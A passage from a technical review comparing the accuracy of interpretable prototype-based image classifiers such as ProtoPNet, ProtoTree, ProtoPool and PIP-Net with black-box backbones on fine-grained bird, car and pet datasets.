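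OPAL needs only a few prototypes per class. With one, it reaches 81.3% accuracy on birds and 84.9% on cars, and with three it reaches 85.2% and 89.6%. Using five instead of three adds less than a percentage point on either dataset, and ten give slightly lower accuracy than five. Carretero and colleagues found that some of the ten respond to uninformative areas or to the background, which suggests that a bird has only a few parts worth matching.

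### Smaller receptive fields

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the picture that can influence its value. A 3 × 3 filter combines a cell with its eight neighbours, and every further layer widens the receptive field. After enough layers, a cell in one corner of the grid can depend on pixels in the opposite corner.

Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most of the backbones used for prototype networks, the average receptive field covers the whole image. The smallest, in VGG-19, covers about 70%. A prototype that ProtoPNet displays as a small rectangle around a bird's beak might therefore also depend on the tail or the branch the bird is sitting on.

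PixPNet takes its features from an earlier layer of the backbone, where the receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm traces each cell of the feature map back through the network to find exactly which pixels it depends on, and PixPNet displays that region. The network keeps projection, max pooling and ten prototypes per class, but replaces the weighted last layer with a plain sum of the ten similarities for each class.

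Stopping early is likely to cost accuracy for two reasons. Earlier layers detect simpler patterns, such as edges and textures, and a small region cannot show how distant parts relate, for example how long the tail is compared with the body. On uncropped pictures, Carmichael and colleagues report these accuracies for VGG backbones:

| Backbone and last layer used | Receptive field (% of picture) | Birds | Cars |
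|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | – |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8 | 77.1 | – |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 86.4 |

Comparing two layers of the same backbone gives the cleanest estimate. Stopping at the fourth pooling layer instead of the fifth lowers accuracy on birds by 2.8 points with VGG-13, 3.4 with VGG-16 and 3.0 with VGG-19. On cars, the same change to VGG-16 lowers accuracy by almost 5 points. In return, the region shrinks to less than a third of its size. It then covers 9.7% of a 224 × 224 picture, about the area of a 70 × 70 square, which is small enough to isolate a head or a wing.

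These losses reflect both a smaller region and a shallower network, and depth matters. A PixPNet that uses only the early layers of ResNet-18 has a receptive field of 15.4%, nearly the same as VGG-16 at the fourth pooling layer, but its accuracy on birds is 57.2%, which is 19 points lower. Carmichael and colleagues give no bird or car results for the shortened backbones without prototypes, so it is unclear how much of the loss a black box with the same layers would share.

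### Which losses can training offset?

Training details unrelated to these constraints can change accuracy as much as the constraints do. ProtoPNet's cluster cost counts only the closest pair of patch and prototype in each training image, so it does not move most of the class's prototypes closer to that image's patches. Atote and Sanchez instead average over several of the closest pairs, which leaves the network's form and number of prototypes unchanged. With ten pairs, accuracy on birds rises by 1.7 to 5.7 points across five backbones, and using more than ten gives no further gain. Some of the gain may be specific to their setup, in which ProtoPNet with VGG-19 starts from 73.2%, nearly 5 points below its published accuracy on cropped birds.

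PixPNet is a second example. With VGG-19 up to the fifth pooling layer, it has the same convolutional layers as the VGG-19 version of ProtoPNet. It reaches 80.1% on uncropped birds, while Chen and colleagues report 72.7% for ProtoPNet. PixPNet still projects its prototypes and uses max pooling, so neither constraint can explain the 7.4-point difference. The likely causes are changes to the training recipe, the similarity measure and the last layer. Carmichael and colleagues gave the cluster and separation losses zero weight, so a prototype network can apparently do well without either. They also tuned their settings on a separate validation set, which they found missing from ProtoPNet's public code, so tuning on the test images doesn't explain PixPNet's advantage.

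In the work on post-hoc prototypes, a plain VGG-19 reached 81.2% on CUB, 1.1 points more than this PixPNet. The two setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the accuracy gap between the 2019 ProtoPNet and a well-trained VGG-19 comes from differences in training.

On this evidence, projection reduces accuracy only slightly when training has already brought the prototypes close to real features. Max pooling and competition between channels reduce it much more when added to a network designed for averaging, but OPAL shows that a network trained around them can avoid the loss. Basing each class on a single match substantially reduces accuracy on birds in both ProtoPNet and OPAL, and switching to richer features recovered only part of the loss. The loss from small receptive fields seems most likely to be unavoidable, because a smaller region contains less of the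 bird. Even with PixPNet's improved training, accuracy is about 3 points lower when the backbone stops one stage earlier.

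## Can a few shared prototypes keep the accuracy?

A ProtoPNet for birds has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and species don't share prototypes. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) object in *ProtoPShare* that a set of 2,000 is too large for people to understand and contains many near-duplicates. Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, for example, each have their own prototype of an eye. The set also grows with the number of classes, so a ProtoPNet for ImageNet-1K would need 10,000 prototypes.

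The near-duplicates may also harm the predictions. ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species, so two prototypes that look alike to a person can end up far apart in feature space. Rymarczyk and colleagues argue that this makes predictions unstable. ProtoPNet's pruning step does not solve the problem. In their experiments it never removed more than 30% of the prototypes, and about 30% of those it removed showed real parts of a bird or car, not background.

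A classifier should lose little accuracy by sharing prototypes between classes that have parts in common. Prothonotary and Wilson's warblers both have yellow feathers, for instance, and one prototype could serve both. But fine-grained classification depends on slight differences between similar parts, and a shared prototype could fail to capture them.

### A decision tree of prototypes

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a binary decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point, or node, has one prototype. An image goes right if one of its patches matches the prototype well and left otherwise. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds a probability for each class. A user can read a prediction as a short series of answers, for example that the bird has a red chest and a black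 wing but no black stripe near the eye, so it is a scarlet tanager.

During training the routing is soft, which means that every image goes both ways with different weights. If *d* is the distance between a node's prototype and the closest patch in the image, the weights are:

right = exp(−*d*)  and  left = 1 − exp(−*d*)

A perfect match gives the right branch all the weight, and the two branches get equal weight at a distance of about 0.69. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the weights along its path. The prediction is the average of all the leaves' class probabilities, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

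Suppose a small tree checks for a red chest and then, on the right branch, for a black wing. If the distances are 0.05 and 0.2, the weights for going right are 0.95 and 0.82. The leaf for birds with both features gets a weight of 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78, the leaf for a red chest without a black wing gets 0.17, and the rest of the tree shares the remaining 0.05. If the first leaf gives the scarlet tanager a probability of 95% and the other leaves give it 0%, the whole tree gives it 74%.

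Gradient descent trains the backbone and the prototypes with cross-entropy alone, without ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses. Gradient descent worked less well for the leaves, so Nauta and colleagues adapted a counting rule from earlier work on neural decision trees. Each training image adds a total of one to the counts for its correct class, split among the leaves in proportion to how much each contributed to the probability of that class. A softmax converts a leaf's counts into class probabilities. Because softmax is exponential, a lead of five gives odds of about 150 to 1 over the next class, while a leaf with no counts keeps equal probabilities for all classes. This probably explains why almost every trained leaf either gives one class most of the probability or is close to uniform.

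The uniform leaves don't help classification, so pruning removes every leaf whose highest class probability is at most 0.01, and every node that no longer separates anything. This shrinks a tree of height 9 from 511 prototypes to about 202 on birds, and a tree of height 11 from 2,047 to about 195 on cars. Accuracy changes by about 0.01 points on both. Projection after pruning has equally little effect on accuracy, because the prototypes are already within 0.002 of a real patch on average.

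The soft tree can also become an ordinary tree that follows a single path per image. When Nauta and colleagues used only the most probable leaf for each bird image, accuracy fell from 82.20% to 82.19%, and 99.9% of the predictions stayed the same. When they instead took the right branch at each node where the weight exceeded 0.5, accuracy was 82.07%. The average path has 8.3 nodes and the longest has 9, so a user has far fewer matches to check than in ProtoPNet.

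Shorter explanations can be less clear, though. A path can consist largely of features that the bird lacks, and "no red feathers, no long beak" fits many species besides the predicted one. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the root can be hard to interpret, and that some show background. One of their trees uses a green leaf to distinguish gray catbirds from black terns. The training photographs usually show the terns against sky or water.

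### How small can the tree be?

A tree of height *h* starts with 2^*h* leaves and 2^*h* − 1 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues trained five trees at each of five heights, with these mean results after pruning and projection:

| Height | Initial leaves | Birds: accuracy | Birds: prototypes | Cars: accuracy | Cars: prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 41.8 | 127 | 53.8 | 127 |
| 8 | 256 | 81.0 | 200 | 85.0 | 195 |
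| 9 | 512 | 82.2 | 202 | 85.6 | 195 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 82.0 | 203 | 86.1 | 196 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 82.4 | 207 | 86.6 | 195 |

A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves for 200 species. If each leaf stands for one species, the tree can never predict the other 72, which limits accuracy to about 64%. The actual accuracy is 41.8%, so the tree also misidentifies many birds from the species it covers. Adding one more level provides enough leaves for every species, and accuracy nearly doubles.

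The number of prototypes left after pruning a ProtoTree hardly changes from height 8 upwards, because the number of classes determines it. Each internal node holds one prototype, and a binary tree has one fewer internal node than leaves, so 196 car models need at least 195 prototypes, almost exactly the number that remains. ProtoTree therefore reduces the number of prototypes per class from ten to about one but cannot go much lower, and a tree for ImageNet-1K would need at least 999.

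On cars, accuracy rises by another 1.6 points between heights 8 and 11, even though the pruned trees are the same size. A taller tree leaves more room for training to produce an uneven shape. Nauta and colleagues suggest that this matters more for cars because car models share fewer parts than bird species do.

### ProtoTree's accuracy against black boxes

Nauta and colleagues report that a single ProtoTree reaches 82.2% accuracy on birds with 202 prototypes and 86.6% on cars with 195. The black-box networks in their table reach 85.8% to 87.5% on birds and 93.6% to 93.8% on cars. The single tree is 3.6 to 5.3 points less accurate on birds and about 7 points less accurate on cars, where it makes roughly twice as many errors. The abstract's claim of competitive accuracy refers to an ensemble of five trees.

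These black boxes are published networks with their own architectures and training methods. The table has no plain ResNet-50, the backbone of every ProtoTree in the paper, so it does not show how much the tree itself lowers accuracy. For birds, the plain network would also need the same pretraining, since Nauta and colleagues used a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. For cars, the plain ResNet-34 that Wang and colleagues trained allows a rough comparison. It reached 92.6% on cropped pictures, 6 points more than ProtoTree reached on uncropped pictures with a larger backbone.

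Nauta and colleagues also conclude that ProtoTree outperforms ProtoPNet on both datasets, but the ProtoPNets in their table use the smaller ResNet-34. On cars, ProtoTree leads ProtoPNet's 86.1% by only half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues report 88.8% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, so using their figure would have reversed the result.

### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum but reduces the number of prototypes after training. Rymarczyk and colleagues first train an ordinary ProtoPNet, then merge the most similar pairs of prototypes in small steps. In each merge, the network drops one prototype, and that prototype's class uses the other instead. The last layer adds the two sets of weights together, so the remaining prototype counts for both classes.

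Distance in feature space is a poor guide to which pairs to merge, because training may have pushed similar prototypes apart. ProtoPShare therefore compares how the prototypes behave on the training images. If *g*(*p*) is the best match of prototype *p* anywhere in an image, the similarity of prototypes *p* and *q* is

1 / Σ [*g*(*p*) − *g*(*q*)]²

where the sum runs over all training images. Two prototypes are similar if they have nearly the same score on every image, however far apart their vectors are. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 classes merged into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

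The measure does not account for where in the image each match occurs, so it could also merge prototypes of two different parts that usually appear together. A user study by Rymarczyk and colleagues gives some reassurance. They showed 57 people pairs of prototypes chosen by this measure next to pairs chosen by distance, and asked which pair was more consistent in meaning. Participants chose the new measure's pair in 195 of 285 answers and the distance pair in 61, and were undecided in 29.

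Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that merging prototypes cannot change a sufficiently confident prediction if the merged prototypes lie close together in feature space. The theorem closely resembles the one for projection in ProtoPNet, but uses the number of merged prototypes instead of the number per class. It doesn't cover the distant pairs that the new measure was designed to find, so only experiments support merging those pairs.

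After each merging step, Rymarczyk and colleagues refit the last layer for 25 iterations. Retraining the prototypes or the backbone as well lowered accuracy, from 74.7% to 63.6% or 65.9% with ResNet-34 on birds. Accuracy also fell less with smaller merging steps, presumably because the last layer could adjust to each change.

As prototypes are merged, accuracy falls slowly at first and then drops sharply at a point that differs between backbones. Even random merging kept accuracy surprisingly high until about half the prototypes were gone, which fits Atote and Sanchez's finding that some ProtoPNets lose little accuracy when a random half of their prototypes is removed. ProtoPShare's similarity measure helps most after the easy duplicates are gone.

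To test whether merging prototypes is worthwhile, Rymarczyk and colleagues compared it with two other ways of getting the same number of prototypes. In the table, "exclusive" is a ProtoPNet that had the smaller number from the start. "Shared from the start" is a model that connects every prototype to every class and is trained with cross-entropy alone.

| Dataset and backbone | Prototypes | Exclusive | Shared from the start | Merged after training |
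|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 400 | 72.6 | 68.3 | 74.7 |
| Birds, ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 74.7 |
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 600 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 480 | 84.7 | 65.4 | 86.4 |
| Cars, DenseNet-121 | 980 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 84.8 |

Merging gives the best result in every row. The large lead with DenseNet-121 on birds is weak evidence for merging, because a ProtoPNet with five prototypes per class should score far above 46.2%, and that training run probably failed. In the other rows, models with merged prototypes are 1.6 to 6.5 points more accurate than models with exclusive ones.

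However, merging does not preserve the full ProtoPNet's accuracy. On birds, the merged ProtoPShare networks are 3.6 to 5.5 points less accurate than the 2019 ProtoPNets, which have 2,000 prototypes and the same backbones. Rymarczyk and colleagues include no black-box network in their comparison, but ProtoPShare is 5.7 to 7.9 points less accurate than the 2019 black-box baselines, which also used cropped birds. The researchers report one accuracy per network without the spread between runs, but losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

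### A common pool for all classes

ProtoPShare needs a fully trained ProtoPNet before merging. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement with ProtoPool, which learns the prototypes and their assignment to classes at the same time. All classes share a pool of 202 prototypes for birds or 195 for cars. Each class has ten slots, and each slot ends up with one prototype from the pool. Any prototype can fill any slot, so several classes can use the same one. The class score starts as a plain sum of the ten slots' similarities.

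Choosing one prototype from a list is an all-or-nothing step, and gradient descent cannot improve it gradually. ProtoPool therefore starts with a soft choice, in which a slot mixes the similarities of all the prototypes. The share of prototype *i* in a slot is

exp(*qᵢ*/τ + *ηᵢ*) / Σ exp(*qₘ*/τ + *ηₘ*)

where *qᵢ* is the slot's learned preference for that prototype, *ηᵢ* is random noise and τ is a "temperature" that training lowers from 1 to 0.001. This is a variant of a method called Gumbel-Softmax. Lowering the temperature exaggerates differences between preferences. Leaving out the noise, a slot with preferences of 2.0 and 1.5 for two prototypes gives them shares of 62% and 38% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at 0.1. For testing, ProtoPool rounds shares above 0.5 up to 1 and all others down to 0.

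Nothing so far would stop a class from filling all ten slots with the same useful prototype. An additional loss term prevents this by penalising overlap between the slots of a class. Rymarczyk and colleagues removed these components one at a time, using ResNet-50:

| Version of ProtoPool | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary softmax instead of Gumbel-Softmax | 80.3 | 64.5 |
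| Without either | 65.1 | 30.8 |
| ProtoPNet's similarity instead of focal similarity | 85.3 | 88.8 |

The way prototypes are assigned to slots has a large effect on accuracy, especially on cars. With an ordinary softmax, a slot is never assigned a single prototype, and Rymarczyk and colleagues observed that the prototypes then tend to converge to the same point in feature space. The rounding may lower accuracy further, because it empties any slot in which no prototype has a share above 0.5.

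With focal similarity (last row), ProtoPool scores a prototype by its best match in the image minus its average match over all cells, instead of by the best match alone. In one example, a prototype for striped wings with a best match of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58. A prototype that matches the whole background equally well would score close to zero. Subtracting the average also lets every cell contribute to the gradient, not just the best-matching one.

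Focal similarity adds at most 0.2 points of accuracy, so the narrow gradient of max pooling does not seem to limit ProtoPool much. Focal similarity mainly improves the explanations. Forty participants rated the salience of the highlighted features from 1 to 5, and gave ProtoPool an average of 3.66, compared with 2.85 without focal similarity and 2.87 for ProtoTree.

Projection also has little effect on ProtoPool's accuracy, which changes by at most 0.5 points in either direction across five combinations of backbone and dataset. Those figures include a refit of the last layer, which may have recovered some of the accuracy lost in projection.

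A shared pool gives users fewer prototypes to learn, but it doesn't necessarily shorten a single explanation, since a class score can still have ten terms. It is less clear how many different prototypes each class uses. If every class used ten, each car prototype would be shared by about ten classes. Rymarczyk and colleagues report an average of 2.73 classes per prototype, which would mean fewer than three different prototypes per class. Many slots may therefore be empty or repeat a prototype.

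### The three networks side by side

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, with the number of prototypes in brackets. Accuracies for ProtoPool and ProtoTree are means of five runs, with the standard error of the mean for ProtoPool and the standard deviation for ProtoTree. The black boxes are the plain backbones that Chen and colleagues trained for birds and Wang and colleagues trained for cars.

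| Dataset and backbone | ProtoPShare | ProtoTree | ProtoPool | Black box | Are the prototype networks comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 74.7 (400) | – | 80.3 ± 0.2 (202) | 82.3 | Yes |
| Birds, ResNet-152 | 73.6 (1,000) | – | 81.5 ± 0.1 (202) | 81.5 | Yes |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 74.7 (1,000) | – | 73.6 ± 0.4 (202) | 80.5 | Yes |
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 76.5 (600) | – | 80.3 ± 0.3 (202) | 82.2 | Yes |
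| Birds, ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | – | 82.2 ± 0.7 (202) | 85.5 ± 0.1 (202) | – | Roughly; cropping differs |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 86.4 (480) | – | 89.3 ± 0.1 (195) | 92.6 | Yes |
| Cars, DenseNet-121 | 84.8 (980) | – | 86.4 ± 0.1 (202) | 92.0 | Yes |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | – | 86.6 ± 0.2 (195) | 88.9 ± 0.1 (195) | – | Roughly; cropping differs |

Accuracies can be compared only within a row, because the backbones differ between rows. The black-box accuracies come from other papers, so even within a row they can be compared only roughly with those of the prototype networks. The published count of 202 for cars with DenseNet-121 may be a mistake for 195.

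ProtoPool is more accurate than ProtoPShare in five of the six rows they share, by 1.6 to 7.9 points, and uses a fifth to a half as many prototypes. The exception is DenseNet-121 on birds, where ProtoPool reaches 73.6%. Rymarczyk and colleagues don't explain this result, but a single unlucky run is unlikely to have caused it because the standard error is small.

ProtoPool also leads ProtoTree by 3.3 points on birds and 2.3 on cars, with the same backbones and equally few prototypes, but the pictures were cropped differently. In their published code for ProtoPShare, Rymarczyk and colleagues crop both training and test birds to the bounding box, and ProtoPool follows the same preparation as ProtoPNet. For ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues crop only some of the training pictures of birds and none of the test pictures, and they use no bounding boxes for cars. ProtoPNet with VGG-19 was 5.3 points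 more accurate on cropped birds than on uncropped ones, which is more than ProtoPool's lead, so it is uncertain whether a pool is more accurate than a tree.

On birds, ProtoPool matches the accuracy of the plain backbone with ResNet-152, but trails it by about 2 points with ResNet-34 and DenseNet-161 and by 6.9 points with DenseNet-121. On cars, it trails by 3.3 and 5.6 points. The tie depends on one of the weaker baselines in the 2019 table, where the plain ResNet-152 was less accurate than the plain ResNet-34.

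### Does sharing itself cost accuracy?

Sharing seems to help when there are few prototypes. ProtoPShare's merged prototypes are more accurate than an equal number of exclusive ones, although part of that advantage may come from starting with 2,000 prototypes. ProtoPool, which starts with a small pool, reaches 80.3% on birds with 202 prototypes and ResNet-34, whereas Peng and colleagues' ProtoPNet with one prototype per class reached 72.6% with a larger backbone. Sharing probably helps because it gives each class several prototypes to match without increasing the total number. On cars, where having a single match per class did little harm, ProtoPool's lead over Peng and colleagues' network is smaller, at 88.9% to 87.7%.

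Badly organised sharing lowers accuracy, more on cars than on birds. Connecting every prototype to every class lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points on cars compared with exclusive prototypes, but by 2 to 9 points on birds. Replacing ProtoPool's Gumbel-Softmax with an ordinary softmax lowered it by 24.4 points on cars and 5.2 on birds. Neither experiment clearly assigned prototypes to classes. ProtoPool's full training method avoids most of this loss.

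ProtoPool is at least as accurate as a full ProtoPNet on most backbones. On birds, it has a tenth of the prototypes but is 0.2 to 3.5 points more accurate than the 2019 ProtoPNets with ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. On cars with ResNet-34, it is half a point more accurate than the ProtoPNet that Wang and colleagues trained. DenseNet-121 is again the exception, where ProtoPool is 6.6 points less accurate on birds and 1.3 points less accurate on cars. Something other than sharing may have caused the loss on birds, since the exclusive ProtoPNet with 1,000 prototypes did even worse on that backbone.

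At least one network with exclusive prototypes, TesNet, is more accurate than ProtoPool on birds. The ProtoPool paper lists TesNet, which has 2,000 prototypes, at 82.7% to 84.8%, or 1.3 to 11.2 points above ProtoPool on the same four backbones. Rymarczyk and colleagues suspect that TesNet benefits from training that keeps its prototypes at right angles to each other, which could help a shared pool too. Their paper also lists TesNet at 92.6% and 92.0% on cars, but these figures are identical to Wang and colleagues' black-box baselines for the same backbones and may be copying errors.

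Enlarging the pool doesn't close ProtoPool's accuracy gap with black-box networks. With ResNet-50, its accuracy stopped rising at about 200 prototypes and about ten slots per class. Rymarczyk and colleagues have no clear explanation, though they suspect that the prototypes become entangled. They don't report a direct test of sharing, which would train ProtoPool once with its shared pool and once with ten exclusive prototypes per class, leaving everything else unchanged. Without that test, the best estimate is that well-organised sharing reduces accuracy little or not at all relative to ProtoPNet. The remaining gap with black-box networks probably has other causes, because ProtoPNet shares no prototypes and has a similar gap on most of the same backbones.

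## Does PIP-Net match its backbone?

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) did without the fixed pool size and the special mechanism for assigning prototypes to classes that ProtoPool needs. They criticised earlier networks mainly for learning prototypes that are hard to interpret, rather than for low accuracy. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree push images of the same class towards the same prototypes, even when the images share no visible part. If a class contains every picture with a sun or a dog, such a network could learn one prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, and a user would struggle to say what it represents.

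### A scoring sheet of channels

PIP-Net treats the backbone's own channels as prototypes, so it can have at most 768 prototypes with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2,048 with ResNet-50. At each cell of the feature grid, a softmax across channels estimates the probability that the corresponding image patch shows each prototype. Max pooling then takes a prototype's highest probability anywhere in the image as its presence score. Since there are no separate prototype vectors, PIP-Net needs no projection.

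Nauta and colleagues also made the grid finer by reducing the step size of the filters in the last layers. This gives 28 × 28 cells with ResNet-50 and 26 × 26 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, instead of the usual 7 × 7.

The last layer computes a weighted sum, as in ProtoPNet, but no weight can be negative, so it works like a scoring sheet on which prototypes can only add to a class's score. Suppose three prototypes appear in a photograph of a scarlet tanager, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and their weights for this species are 6, 4 and 2 (all values are invented for illustration). The class score is 5.7 + 3.6 + 1.6 = 10.9. If the cardinal class uses only the second prototype, with a weight of 3, its score is 0.90 × 3 = 2.7.

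A picture that contains none of the known parts scores close to zero for every class, so PIP-Net can leave it unclassified. Nauta and colleagues tested this with score thresholds that accept 95% of bird pictures. With these thresholds, the bird network also accepted 1.1% of car pictures and 8.1% of pictures of cats and dogs.

### Training without and with labels

For the first 10 epochs, PIP-Net learns prototypes without class labels. It receives two differently augmented versions of each image and compares the shares *z*′ and *z*″ of corresponding cells:

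alignment loss = −average over cells of log(*z*′ · *z*″)

The loss is zero only if both versions give the whole share to the same channel. If both split it equally between the same two channels, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though they agree perfectly. Training therefore favors assigning each patch clearly to one prototype.

A network could satisfy this loss trivially by assigning every patch of every image to one channel. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents that. It adds up each prototype's presence scores over a batch of images, applies the tanh function, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and takes the negative logarithm. A prototype with a total of 0.1 contributes a loss of 2.3, one with a total of 1 contributes 0.27, and one with a total of 3 contributes less than 0.01. The loss therefore pushes each prototype to appear somewhere in the batch, but barely decreases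 further if the prototype appears often.

The next 60 epochs train the whole network with a classification loss added to the other two. During this stage, PIP-Net replaces each class score *s* with log(*s*² + 1) before the softmax, which makes a class's probability proportional to *s*² + 1. This encourages a short scoring sheet, with few nonzero weights. If the tanager and the cardinal were the only classes, an ordinary softmax would turn scores of 10.9 and 2.7 into a probability of 99.97% for the tanager, and removing the cardinal's weight would barely raise it. PIP-Net's version gives 93.5%, which rises to 99.2% when the cardinal's weight is set to zero. At test time, the network uses the unmodified scores.

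### Accuracy and size

Nauta and colleagues trained each version three times on birds, cars and Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of 37 cat and dog breeds. A prototype is "in use" if it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. The last column shows the number of prototypes in a single image that have a presence score above 0.1 and matter for the predicted class.

| Dataset and backbone | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Weights equal to zero | Prototypes per prediction |
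|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 ± 0.2 | 495 | 99.3% | 4 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 731 | 99.7% | 5 |
| Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.2 ± 0.5 | 515 | 99.4% | 4 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 86.5 ± 0.3 | 669 | 99.8% | 4 |
| Pets, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 172 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 88.5 ± 0.2 | 346 | 99.5% | 5 |

When PIP-Net classifies birds with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, its last layer has 153,600 weights. About 1,100 of them are nonzero, or five or six per species, so a user can read the entire reasoning for one species in a few lines.

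The accuracy on birds seems reproducible. *Personalized Interpretability* reports 84.3 ± 1.0% for retrained ConvNeXt-Tiny versions, which is the same mean as the original result but with a much wider spread. *Beyond L₂* (2026), a paper on the size of explanations, lists PIP-Net at 82.7% on birds and 88.7% on pets, close to the original ResNet-50 results.

### Two baselines, two answers

Nauta and colleagues call these accuracies competitive, but their results table includes only prototype networks. The main paper gives no accuracy for a plain ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds, cars or pets. Its only comparison with a black box is on PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes with outlined parts, where PIP-Net reached 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%. Nauta and colleagues left further tuning for accuracy on that dataset to future work.

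Later papers supply the missing baselines, and they disagree:

| Dataset and backbone | PIP-Net | Plain backbone, Carretero and colleagues | Gap | Plain backbone, *ProtoQuant* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 84.2 | +0.1 | 88.4 | −4.1 |
| Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.2 | 87.8 | +0.4 | 92.4 | −4.2 |
| Pets, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.0 | 91.0 | +1.0 | – | – |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | – | – | 84.5 | −2.5 |
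| Cars, ResNet-50 | 86.5 | – | – | 89.0 | −2.5 |

Carretero and colleagues compare PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt-Tiny they trained themselves, but they almost certainly copied their PIP-Net figures from the original 2023 results, since the two sets are identical down to the standard deviations. PIP-Net appears to match or slightly beat its backbone on all three datasets in their table, but the two networks were trained in different setups. The baseline trained for 30 epochs and PIP-Net for 70 in total.

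That baseline may also be weak. Carretero and colleagues report that ConvNeXt-Base, a larger network of the same family, reached only 82.1% on both birds and cars, although it was more accurate than ConvNeXt-Tiny on their other three datasets. Either the training recipe didn't suit birds and cars, or one of the two identical figures is a copying error. PIP-Net is still several points behind this baseline on dog breeds and flowers.

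*ProtoQuant* also copies PIP-Net's accuracies but compares them with much stronger plain networks. Its training recipe includes MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of training images, and label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities less extreme. Nauta and colleagues don't mention using any of these to train PIP-Net, which might also have benefited from them. The loss of about 4 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny therefore can't be attributed to the prototypes alone.

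Neither baseline is matched to PIP-Net, so its true accuracy gap on birds and cars is unknown. PIP-Net is probably less accurate, because a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny can evidently reach 88% on birds, and PIP-Net would need to gain 4 points from better training alone to catch up. But PIP-Net does much better than its structure might suggest. When Carretero and colleagues added its combination of max pooling and a channel softmax to a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, accuracy on birds fell to 54.6%. PIP-Net's pretraining, finer grid or longer training must make up for most of that loss.

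### How much comes from the newer backbone?

Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-Tiny makes PIP-Net 2.3 points more accurate on birds, 1.7 on cars and 3.5 on pets. In *ProtoQuant*, the same replacement improves the plain network by 3.9 points on birds and 3.4 on cars. PIP-Net gains only 50–60% as much as the plain network on those two datasets, so it falls further behind. ProtoPNet showed a similar pattern, gaining accuracy on weak backbones and losing it on strong ones.

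The backbone also explains PIP-Net's apparent lead over some older prototype networks. On cars with ResNet-50, PIP-Net (86.5%) is level with ProtoTree (86.6%) and 2.4 points below ProtoPool (88.9%), and it remains slightly below ProtoPool even with ConvNeXt-Tiny. On birds, the ResNet-50 version is again level with ProtoTree and 3.5 points below ProtoPool, but ProtoTree and ProtoPool started from iNaturalist weights, while Nauta and colleagues say only that they used pretrained backbones for PIP-Net.

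PIP-Net's clearest advance is in its explanations, and their quality also depends on the backbone. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same annotated body part. On bird test images, purity was 0.93 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.65 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. The finer grid may be just as important. *ProtoQuant* reports a purity of only 0.34 for a PIP-Net with the standard 7 × 7 grid, although that version also kept most of its backbone frozen.

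### The 2025 re-evaluation

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, using a 7 × 7 grid for all three networks and cropping the bird and car pictures to the bounding box. They tuned the settings for each dataset in 50 trials. They held back 30% of the images for testing and divided the rest into four parts, then did four runs, each training on three parts and validating on the other. Choosing a model on the same images used to test it tends to overstate its accuracy, and this split avoids that.

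The tests covered birds, cars and two collections of animal pictures, NICO and AwA2. NICO has ten classes and was split so that the training and test pictures had different backgrounds. In AwA2, the network has to identify which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, an animal has. The table gives mean accuracy over the four runs.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
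| Birds | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 74.0 ± 0.6 |
| Cars | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 0.3 |
| NICO | 90.0 ± 1.3 | 89.9 ± 0.9 | 91.4 ± 0.3 |
| AwA2 | 43.9 ± 3.0 | 46.3 ± 6.5 | 62.4 ± 2.7 |

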